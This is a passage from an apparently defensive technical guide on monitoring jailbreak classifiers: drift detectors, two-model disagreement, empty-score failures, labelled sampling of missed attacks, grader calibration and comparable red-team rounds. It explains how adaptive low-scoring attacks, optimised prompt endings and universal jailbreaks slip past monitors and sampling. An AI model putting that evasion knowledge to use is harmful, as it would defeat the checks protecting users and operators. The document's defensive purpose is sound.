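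This arrangement weakens the guarantee. The correction for 50 bets covers only 50 exchanges, but a long stream starts thousands of bets. Leong also did not prove that the inequality holds when every p-value comes from the same frozen reference. The mathematics assumes that exchanges arrive in no particular order, which multi-turn conversations and daily traffic patterns both violate. The remaining evidence is the measured false alarm rate, which was between 0% and 1% on 200 ordinary streams per classifier. This was an easy test because Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores that made up the reference.

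Keeping false alarms low also meant missing more shifts. With κ at 0.3, the detector caught every shift in the two small classifiers but only 57% to 77% in the two large ones. When the changed prompts built up gradually to 20% of Llama Guard's traffic, the detector caught 13% of the shifts, while the KS monitor caught 97%. Leong now claims no advantage in detection for the martingale, and has replaced an earlier comparison that strongly favoured it but could not be reproduced. The remaining benefit is convenience for operators who monitor many classifiers.

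Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detectors, an older method, add up small deviations over a long period. In a simulation with one classifier, Leong found that a CUSUM detector could detect a change in 4% of traffic after about 930 exchanges, while a KS monitor with a window of 100 needed a change in 20% of traffic. Results on mixed harmless traffic conflict. The detector raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run, but in another run of nominally the same experiment the false-alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why the runs differed. The method is worth trying, but operators should test it on their own traffic before relying on it.

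### The distribution of internal representations

Two sets of exchanges can have similar scores and quite different activations. A monitor can compare the activations directly with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity of two exchanges is 1 if their activations are identical and falls towards 0 as the activations move apart. The statistic rises when exchanges in the window are more like one another than like those in the reference. In Leong's tests on 120 shifted streams, the statistic raised an alarm every time on the first full window of 100 changed exchanges. Its false alarm rate on ordinary windows was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier, but each classifier was tested on only 30 such windows. The response was the same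 for every kind of shift, so an operator would learn that the traffic had changed but not how much the change mattered.

Activations are still worth monitoring because the obvious alternative, the classifier's confidence, can stay high after the classifier has failed. This happened in a simulation by Sahoo and colleagues. Their classifier used embeddings, lists of 896 or 1,024 numbers that a language model produces for each comment. They trained it on 7,000 comments and added noise to the embeddings of 2,000 others. The AUROC fell by less than 5% while the noise stayed below 0.01 per number, then collapsed between 0.01 and 0.02.

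The formula for a linear classifier explains why confidence held up. The noise ε adds w · ε to the score, which moves some comments across the boundary in each direction. Confidence depends only on a score's distance from the boundary, and the noise doesn't pull scores towards the boundary. So a comment that lands far on the wrong side gets a wrong label with high confidence.

The noise was larger than its magnitude of 0.02 suggests. Random noise of 0.02 on each of an embedding's 896 numbers adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length and rotates it by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues put the rotation at about 1 degree, which would be correct if the whole embedding moved by 2% of its length in one direction. They also report a collapse when every embedding moves the same small distance in the same direction. That is hard to explain, because such a move adds nearly the same amount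 to every score and should leave their order almost intact. The simulation therefore supports the limited conclusion that confidence is a bad estimate of accuracy. Mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73 over 2,000 comments, which is far too large a drop to be random variation. A monitor that tested for any change in confidence would have raised an alarm, but the operator could not have told from the confidence that the classifier was doing no better than chance.

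Sandoval and Topcu use labelled examples to train small probes on the classifier's activations, which predict the probability that each verdict is wrong. They use one probe for passed exchanges, where the only possible error is missed harm, and another for blocked exchanges, where the only possible error is refusing something harmless. The monitor then counts exchanges with a high estimated chance of error and can raise an alarm without further labels. On one dataset, with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier, the probes identified 70% of the unsafe exchanges it had passed, compared with 22% for probes that used only its confidence score. The classifier tends to be confident when it misses harm, so its scores are of little use for detecting these errors.

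In each test of the alarm, the share of exchanges from a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on rose steadily from zero towards 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The tests covered ten categories, with ten runs each. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 exchanges from the new category had arrived. A simpler KS monitor on the classifier's scores also raised an alarm in every run, at a slightly higher median share of 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams, where the probe monitor raised 14.

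Updating the reference after each alarm can cause the monitor to miss later attacks. Sandoval and Topcu ran series of attacks against the same deployment and added each attack to the reference once it had been dealt with. Two later attacks, arriving fourth and fifth in their series, raised no alarm because the reference already contained so much attack traffic that they didn't stand out. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell how much harm had got through. The experiments were simulated, and no attacker was trying to avoid detection.

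### Why rare attacks stay hidden

In all these experiments the new material made up a large share of traffic. Suppose instead that a share e of exchanges changes, from scores distributed as F to scores distributed as G, and the rest stay as they were. The live distribution becomes

(1 − e)F + eG

and it differs from the old one by e(G − F). F(x) and G(x) are shares between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the KS statistic can't move by more than e apart from sampling noise. That limit holds however strange the new exchanges are.

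The noise sets the smallest change that a monitor can detect. For a window and a reference of n scores each, the textbook 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n). With n at 100 this comes to 0.19, so at least 19% of traffic has to change before the expected gap reaches the alarm level, which agrees well with the 20% in Leong's simulation. Turning the formula round gives the sample size for a given share:

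n ≈ 2 × (1.36 / e)²

If attacks make up 1 in 10,000 exchanges, the window and the reference each need about 370 million exchanges, or 37 days of traffic on the invented service. At that service's own rate of 1 in 100,000, each would take ten years to collect. These figures are for a single test. A monitor that tests repeatedly needs a higher alarm level and even larger samples.

Waiting 37 days would not help anyway, because ordinary traffic changes by far more than 1 part in 10,000 over that time, as school terms begin and customers come and go. A monitor that sensitive would raise alarms constantly.

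The table applies the same formula to the three changes introduced earlier for the invented service. The sample size is the one at which the expected gap equals the 5% level.

| Change | Escalations a day (548,000 before) | Largest gap in scores | Exchanges needed in each sample | Time to collect the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers adapt: mean attack score falls from 4 to 3 | 7 fewer | 0.000004 | 250 billion | 69 years |
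| Ordinary traffic changes: mean harmless score rises from 0 to 0.3 | 968,000 | 0.12 | 260 | 2 seconds |
| Protected model replaced: every score falls by 0.5 | 179,000 | 0.20 | 95 | 1 second |

Other detectors have the same problem. In Leong's martingale, a typical ordinary exchange reduces a bet's money by about 40%, so five or six of them wipe out the 14-fold gain from one extreme score. Monitoring only the escalated exchanges helps somewhat, since attacks make up 1 in 5,500 of those on the invented service. But if attacks first appeared at that rate, the monitor would still need about 110 million escalated exchanges, or 200 days of traffic, to detect them, and it would miss any attack that the first stage had failed to escalate.

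An attack that beats a classifier gets a low score, like a harmless exchange, which makes G similar to F and shrinks the gap even when attacks are common. Leong tested this with 22 prompts that had been altered until one of the small classifiers scored them as safe. That classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, although every prompt after the switch was an attack. The same prompts raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs with Llama Guard, which still scored most of them as unsafe. A test with 22 prompts can't establish a detection rate, but the direction of the result is what one would expect.

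### Disagreement between two classifiers

The operator can score each exchange with a second classifier, ideally one the attacker hasn't targeted, and raise an alarm if its score is far from the first classifier's. Because every exchange gets its own comparison, rare attacks don't disappear in an average.

Leong used automated search to find endings for 100 harmful prompts that would fool one small classifier, and it scored 49 of the altered prompts as safe. A second small classifier disagreed strongly on 46 of the 49, and Llama Guard on 37. Treating strong disagreement from either model as an alarm caught 48. When random text of the same length replaced the optimised endings, Llama Guard raised the alarm in only 6 of the 49 cases, so most of the signal came from the attack itself and not from odd-looking text. All of this evidence comes from one kind of attack on one classifier.

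Disagreement between two classifiers can only reveal mistakes that they don't share. When Leong tried a pair of general-purpose language models on 50 harmful prompts, they disagreed on one. Both had recognised the content as harmful, so the lack of disagreement did no harm, but they would also have agreed if both had wrongly judged the prompts harmless. An attacker who knows about the second classifier can sometimes evade both.

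False alarms are the other limit. Leong set the thresholds for the small classifiers and Llama Guard so that 5% of clean inputs would trigger an alarm, which would mean 500,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a cheap general-purpose model, did better as the second classifier, flagging 41 of the 49 prompts and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. If those rates held on the service, it would flag about 15 of the 18 attacks that the service misses each day, along with 70,000 harmless exchanges. It costs about 3 cents per 1,000 calls, so running it on all 10 million daily exchanges would cost about $330 a day.

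Nobody could read all the disagreements, but attacks would make up about 1 in 4,700 of them, compared with 1 in 550,000 of all traffic, so an operator can draw extra labelled samples from them. Detection was worse in other languages. In Spanish, GPT-4o mini flagged 31 of the 49 prompts.

### Empty and invalid scores

Missing results are the easiest classifier failure to detect, provided the software records them. Reasoning models are prone to returning nothing when the operator limits their output to save money. Three models gave Leong no valid scores with a limit of 16 tokens, but with a limit of 500 they gave valid scores 99% to 100% of the time and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

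The dangerous settings are in between. For OpenAI's o3, Leong found that half of the replies contained a score at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with an optimised ending. At a limit of 80, the fitted curve gives a valid score for 99.7% of the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the attack prompts got one in the test. An operator who checked that limit on ordinary traffic would conclude that the monitor was working. The attack prompts were also longer than the harmless ones, so the difference may be due to length rather than harmfulness, though the danger to a service is the same either way. The curves come from a single model with a single instruction.

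The software's default determines how an empty reply is scored. Leong's program recorded it as 1.0, the most harmful score, which at first made 12 of 31 language models appear to flag everything. A default of 0 would have let every attack through. The operator should log an empty reply as a failure and send the exchange to another check. Raising the token limit doesn't always solve the problem. With at least 200 tokens, two of the models Leong retested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, still returned no valid score for any of ten attack prompts, although they scored harmless prompts correctly.

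A better check than the overall rate of empty replies is to send the fixed attack prompts from the baseline record through the live system every hour or so and count how many get a score. If o3 screened the invented service with a limit of 80 tokens, it would return empty replies for about 28,000 harmless exchanges a day, which would make the 87 unscored attacks hard to notice in the overall rate.

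### What the monitors are good for

Monitors without labels are worth running because they are good at detecting faults and large changes, such as a replaced model whose scores have shifted, a second stage that has stopped responding, a new customer with unusual traffic, or an attack so widespread that it makes up several per cent of exchanges. A KS monitor on a busy service can detect some of these within seconds, when they would otherwise take days to notice.

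After an alarm, the operator should first run the fixed test sets again. If the scores differ from those at launch, something in the system has changed, and the version records should show what. If the scores are the same, the traffic has changed, and the counts by product, language and topic will usually show where. The operator can then have people label a sample of the new traffic to find out whether it is harmful. Moving the threshold automatically is riskier. Leong found that an automatic adjustment of the decision rule often failed.

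The absence of alerts is good evidence that the system is running and that most traffic still looks as it did, but it gives almost no evidence about the share of jailbreaks the classifier misses. To measure that share, people have to read exchanges that the classifier passed or replay suspected jailbreaks against it.

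## Estimating missed attacks from labelled samples

To estimate the miss rate, someone has to label exchanges that the classifier passed, because blocked traffic contains only the attacks it caught. If reviewers at the invented service read all 10,090 of a day's blocks and find 82 attacks, the blocks would look the same whether the service had missed another 18 attacks or another 1,800.

Overall accuracy doesn't help to estimate missed attacks either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. On the invented service, a classifier that blocked nothing would be right 99.999% of the time.

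Labelling a random sample of passed traffic works if misses are common. Estimating a miss rate p to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96(1 − p)/p labels. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those that the keyword filter left up, so estimating that rate would take about 2,200 labels. The invented service passes 18 attacks among 9.99 million exchanges, so it would need 53 million labels, more than five days of traffic.

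### Dividing passed traffic by score

Missed attacks tend to score higher than harmless exchanges, so reviewers can find more of them by looking near the threshold. Stratified sampling does this without biasing the estimate:

1. The operator sorts the passed exchanges into groups by score.
2. Reviewers label a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the groups near the threshold.
3. The operator multiplies the share of attacks in each sample by the size of its group and adds up the results.

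With N for the number of exchanges in a group, n for the number labelled and k for the attacks found among them,

estimated missed attacks = Σ N · k / n

where the sum runs over all groups. Dividing this estimate by itself plus the number of attacks caught gives the miss rate. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because the sample within each group is random. Poor scores only make it less precise. In Wei and colleagues' comment data, the best choice of groups and sample sizes saved up to half of the labels that a random sample would have taken, and the worst choices saved none.

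The table applies the method to one day of the invented service, with 20,000 labels.

| Group of passed exchanges | Size | Labelled | Attacks present | Attacks reviewers expect to find | Missed attacks each find stands for | 95% upper limit if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 500,000 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.12 | 100 | 300 |
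| Bottom | 9.48 million | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1,896 | 5,700 |

At two minutes per label, this takes about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work. On nearly nine days out of ten, reviewers would find only the 5 or so attacks near the threshold, so the estimate would be about 5. On most of the remaining days, they would also find one attack in the middle group, and the estimate would jump to about 105. The estimates average 18, but hardly any of them are close to 18.

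The upper limits come from the rule of three. With 82 attacks caught, 5 missed attacks found and up to 5,700 more undetected in the bottom group, the miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 99%.

A simple random sample of 20,000 passed exchanges would almost certainly contain no attacks, but it would put the upper limit on missed attacks at 1,500. Stratifying finds a few real attacks, which are useful for retraining, but gives a looser limit on attacks with low scores. An operator who mainly wants a tight limit should move labels to the bottom group. The textbook allocation, which minimises the variance of the estimate, gives each group labels in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of exchanges in the group and p is the share that are attacks. Here that would mean about 800 labels near the threshold, 8,500 in the middle and 10,700 at the bottom. Wei and colleagues estimate p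 with a small pilot sample from each group, but on this service the pilots would nearly always contain no attacks, so the operator would have to guess p.

Pinterest uses a version without fixed groups, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system draws posts with a probability that rises with their views and risk score, then weights each labelled post by the inverse of that probability. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's probability above zero, because the estimate would miss violations in posts that could never be drawn. Compared with sampling by views alone, this method raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the paper's simulation, raising the score to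 the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few posts then carried very large weights.

### Attacks with low scores

Suppose attackers learn to write attacks that score exactly like ordinary traffic. The invented service now misses almost all 100 attacks a day. About 95 of them are in the bottom group, 5 are in the middle and hardly any are near the threshold. Reviewers label 20,000 exchanges as before, but find no missed attacks on four days out of five. The typical estimate falls from 5 to 0 while the true number of missed attacks rises from 18 to 100. The number of caught attacks also falls almost to zero, but the same would happen if the attackers had given up.

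The upper limit of 5,700 still holds and is the figure to report. Labelling 5,000 exchanges from the bottom group every day for a month would reduce it to about 190 a day, but would take 5,000 hours for that group alone. The calculation also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate all month, which is unlikely if a new jailbreak is spreading. Sampling is worst at ruling out low-scoring attacks, and these are the ones an operator has most reason to fear because adaptive attackers aim for low scores.

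To find some of these missed attacks, an operator can run a second model, group the exchanges on which it disagrees with the classifier, and label a larger share of that group. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports tests from early 2025 in which general-purpose models did better than the specialised detectors then on sale when asked only whether a prompt was harmful. A general-purpose model is therefore a good candidate for the second model. Attacks that both models miss stay in the bottom group.

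### Correcting for the grader's errors

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In practice the grader, whether a person or a model, makes mistakes of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that it marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it marks as harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

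true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% marks 20% of 1,000 red-team replies as harmful. The corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%.

The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With θ for the corrected rate, n for the number of replies graded, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless replies with human labels, the variance is approximately

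[ measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 200 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is about 13% to 22%. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, and very little comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity. When θ is close to zero, uncertainty about the sensitivity has almost no effect but uncertainty about the specificity still has its full effect, so most of the human labels for calibration should go to harmless replies.

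The correction is too imprecise to be useful at the attack rates found in live traffic. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% grades all 9.99 million exchanges that the invented service passes. It marks about 10,000 as harmful, of which 16 are attacks. To correct the total, the operator has to subtract the expected false alarms, which requires knowing the false-alarm rate. If the grader made 10 mistakes on 10,000 harmless exchanges in calibration, the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected number of missed attacks could be from −9,300 to 5,800.

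The grader is still useful for finding attacks. If people read the 10,000 exchanges it marked, they would find 16 of the 18 missed attacks in about 330 hours, half the time the stratified sample took. This assumes the grader catches 90% of attacks that beat the classifier, and nobody can check that without a good number of them to test it on. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model graders for customer-transaction agents, points out that if a grader marks nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate, so the operator needs independent human labels.

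Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate, but correct it once the grader's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They treat a sudden rise as suspect, so the system grades the same posts again and experts check the positives that contribute most to the estimate. Operators sampling chat traffic should do the same even with human labellers, because one mistaken label in the invented service's bottom group would add 1,896 missed attacks to the estimate.

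A grader calibrated on one model's replies may be miscalibrated for another's. The correction for grader errors divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. At very low rates, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points if J is 0.85 and by 10 points if J is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a grader whose J was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. On those questions, using one calibration for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An operator who replaces the protected model should therefore have people label some of the new model's replies before comparing miss rates.

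### How reliable model graders are on jailbreak replies

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. One grader was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small open chat models given a short grading instruction. The attack success rates below are derived from Gao's figures.

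| Grader | Harmful replies it found | Marked replies that were harmful | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The same replies therefore give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. When Gao added harmless text around replies that the chat models had correctly marked as harmful, between 57% and 100% of the models' verdicts changed for at least one kind of addition, compared with 3% for the classifier. However, an automated search that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 of its confident verdicts. Two human annotators checked 80 of the altered replies, and in two cases one of them mistook a harmful reply for a refusal because it opened like one.

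In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results for four specialised graders, including the HarmBench classifier. They collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders were right little more than half the time. Part of the gap with Gao's result arises because people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. These accuracy figures therefore describe difficult replies and shouldn't be applied to a whole test. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, although the percentages printed beside the harmful and harmless counts are reversed.

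Using several graders protects against grading errors less than it seems to, because the graders can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When all the other graders had misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually had too.

Both studies correct attack success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of replies marked harmful that really are harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the grader missed. Precision also changes with the share of harmful replies in the test. The HarmBench classifier's 84% precision applies to a set in which 45% of replies were harmful. With the same error rates and 1% of replies harmful, its precision would be about 6%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to other test sets better than precision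 does, though still imperfectly.

Neither study tested a current frontier model as the grader, and Gao didn't tune the instructions. A developer with a stronger grader and a detailed rubric may do considerably better, but can only confirm this by checking the grader against human labels on its own red-team replies.

### When the grader changes

Changing the grader shifts the measured miss rate. The grader may change without notice, because some vendors can point an existing model name to a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, checked for such changes by having every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

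*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a monitor. The operator keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and mixes them into the grader's work at a steady rate. Changes in the defence or the traffic can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels moves, the grader has changed. Li tracks this gap with the same kind of betting method that Leong used for classifier scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon after, the operator attributes the change to the grader. The anchors must therefore appear often enough for their alarm to come in time. In tests on chat answers, the method detected a change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. A common alternative, a significance test repeated on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had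 changed.

The average gap between two versions' scores can miss the worst kind of change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. One new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote sensible comments about each. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls before any switch. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can recalibrate. If items have changed order, the old items need new scores. If the scores have bunched together, the new version is unfit for use.

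To compare periods before and after a change of grader, the operator runs the new grader on the old sample. Suppose the old grader marked 4% of January's red-team replies as harmful, and the new one marks 7% of June's. If the new grader marks 6.5% of January's replies, then 2.5 points of the apparent rise come from the grader and 0.5 from the defence or the attacks. For samples of live traffic, the operator must also weight the results by the original group sizes.

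When the grading criteria change, the whole series needs re-grading at once. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that applying new criteria to 800 old runs of airline customer-service agents changed the verdict in 77 runs, in both directions, and made two models swap places. Comparing re-graded runs with runs that still had their old verdicts would have mixed differences in grading with differences in the agents' behaviour. People should read a sample of the changed verdicts, since the new grader may be the one that is wrong.

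### Labellers, privacy and retention

The example's two minutes per label is optimistic for specialist subjects. Deciding whether a long reply about chemistry gives real help towards a weapon requires a chemist and may take much longer. Even at two minutes each, 20,000 labels would cost $67,000 for a single day's estimate at a hypothetical $100 an hour, and three labels per exchange would triple that. Pinterest cut its cost per thousand labels by about 95% by having a model do most of the labelling and people check a subsample. This also spares reviewers from seeing most of the harmful material. The saving is smaller when attacks are as rare as on the invented service, because people have to check the model's false alarms.

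When people label passed traffic, they mostly read strangers' harmless private conversations. The 20,000 exchanges in the example contain about five attacks. An operator can remove names and account details before review, but users often identify themselves in what they write. Dobi and colleagues keep their samples in access-controlled tables with retention limits, and their grader receives posts and metadata without user identities. A collection of successful jailbreaks needs even tighter access controls, because it contains the harmful replies.

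Retention limits also determine how far back an operator can re-grade. Once the text is deleted, the operator can still document the old estimate with the stored verdicts, scores and group sizes, but no new grader can check it. Red-team exchanges contain no customer data, so an operator can keep them much longer and use them as anchors, though they can't replace samples of live traffic. If some customers' contracts forbid storage, their traffic never enters the sample, and the estimate doesn't cover attacks sent through their accounts.

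## Repeating red-team tests so that the results compare

Sampling live traffic rarely finds attacks that score like harmless exchanges. Red-teamers can produce such attacks deliberately, and operators can repeat the exercise to check whether the defence still works. The results are difficult to compare because testers, tools and rewards change between rounds, and each round produces only a few successful attacks.

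### Fixed sets of old attacks

The easiest test to repeat uses a fixed set of known jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has published a benchmark of this kind. Testers grade a system with a standard safety benchmark, then apply widely shared jailbreaks and report how much worse it does. Testers use the same attacks on every system, so the results are easy to compare.

Fixed tests also make a defence look stronger than it is, partly because developers see the published attacks and tend to block their exact wording. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore rewrote published jailbreaks for their tests instead of copying them. An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Testers who adapt their attacks have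 repeatedly broken defences that had passed fixed tests.

A fixed set of attacks is still the right way to check that repaired faults stay repaired, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After adding mitigations, OpenAI ran the same attack again and the rate was 0%. That result covers only one attack, but the operator can repeat the test before every release and will know that the repair has failed if the attack succeeds.

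Each entry in the set should include several rewordings and several harmful questions, because a filter that recognises only one wording would pass a test that used only that wording. Models' replies also vary from run to run, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the attack no longer works. If an attack worked 10% of the time before it was fixed and the fault has fully returned, testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

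### What to hold constant

A red-team round is comparable to an earlier one when testers of similar skill put similar effort into attacking the new system. They get the same target questions, information, access and pay as in the earlier round, and their results are graded with the same rubric. The operator records every change.

Some changes between tests are unavoidable. Target questions become less useful as developers train on exchanges that contain them, so the operator can replace half of them at a time and report the results for the retained half separately. Returning testers also know the defence better. OpenAI works with the same outside firms across launches because they build up this knowledge. It helps them find faults, but a rise in successful attacks may come from practice instead of a weaker defence.

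The operator can allow for this by keeping an old version of the defence running and asking every tester to attack it first. A better design is to run the old and new systems side by side and assign testers to them at random, so that any change in skill, tools or pay affects both. However, half the effort then goes into a system that is about to be replaced. In its automated tests of disallowed content, OpenAI similarly compares a new model with recent versions of earlier models. It warns that scores from outside the comparison are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change.

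Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of Anthropic's classifiers and documented what they changed between the second and the third. They did not measure the effect of each change, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Part of the test | First two systems | Last two systems | Likely effect on vulnerabilities found per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions | Eight | Four of the eight replaced | Unknown |
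| Help for testers | The target questions | Also the old questions and their rubrics | Higher |
| Access | Credits that queries used up | No credits needed | Lower, because extra queries cost nothing |
| Pay | Lower maximum | Up to $35,000, with more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones | Unclear, because testers have more reason to persist but less reason to submit partial successes |
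| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Opus 4 | Opus 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Probably small, because the classifiers do most of the blocking |

### Three measures

Cunningham and colleagues mainly use the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. Dividing by queries adjusts for rounds of different sizes, but a tester who uses a script to send thousands of slightly varied queries can lower the rate without any improvement in the defence.

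Another weakness of the query count is that it depends on the classifier. To exclude people who joined the programme for free use of the model, the researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier pushes more users above 5%, which adds their queries to the denominator and lowers the rate.

"Hours to the first vulnerability" can mean the time the successful tester spent or the combined time all testers had spent by then. For Anthropic's production system, the successful tester reported spending 30 hours, and the combined time was somewhere between that and the round's total of 1,736 hours. To calculate the combined time, an operator also needs the hours of testers who found nothing.

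Comparing the fastest discovery in each round favours rounds with few discoveries. Suppose the time to find a serious jailbreak follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system. On average, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take a little over 2 hours, the fastest of five would take 6, and a single discovery would take 30. Cunningham and colleagues cite the production system's 30 hours as the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But testers found only one vulnerability in that system, so one would expect its minimum time to be the longest even if all four systems were equally hard to break.

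The number of universal jailbreaks depends on how "universal" is defined. The figures below include only attacks that got answers to all eight questions. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in a domain, so they would also count an attack that got seven of the eight answered. An operator should keep a record of how many questions each attack got answered, so that it can apply a different definition later.

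### Anthropic's four systems

The table gives the results with exact 95% intervals for the rates, calculated as for the first two systems earlier.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
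| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0 | 30 hours |

The four rates are in the hoped-for order, but their intervals overlap so much that a single rate of 0.015 per thousand fits them all. The upper end of the production system's interval is about 200 times the lower end.

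Systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. If the cascade were no stronger than the last-generation system, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 11% of the time. The figure for the production system is 15%. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are stronger as a group, though it would be weaker after allowing for the changes to the test and for testers who send many related queries.

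There is almost no evidence for ranking the newer systems against each other. The cascade and the production system underwent the same revised test. If they were equally strong, the production system would do at least this well relative to the cascade about half the time.

A larger round could settle the matter, at a price. With r₁ and r₂ for the two rates, the number of queries needed for each system is approximately

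n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√r₁ − √r₂)²)

where 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell the last-generation system's rate from one half as high, n is about 2.4 million. Testers would expect to find 46 vulnerabilities in one system and 23 in the other. The four rounds together had 1.7 million queries. At the pace of the production round, which was 114 queries an hour, 2.4 million would take about 21,000 hours for each system, or more than ten years of one person's full-time work.

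The precision of the comparison depends on the number of successes, so an operator can improve it by also counting lesser successes, such as attacks that get answers to two questions. If these were ten times as common as serious ones, the same comparison would take about 240,000 queries per system. This assumes that a defence that stops more of the lesser attacks also stops more of the serious ones.

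A bounty programme also tests a defence only against the people who take part, and more queries would not fix that. The cascade's zero in the table leaves out the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report those only in a footnote, which omits the number of jailbreaks and the hours spent.

### How long experts take

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses its own specialists and records how long they need to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

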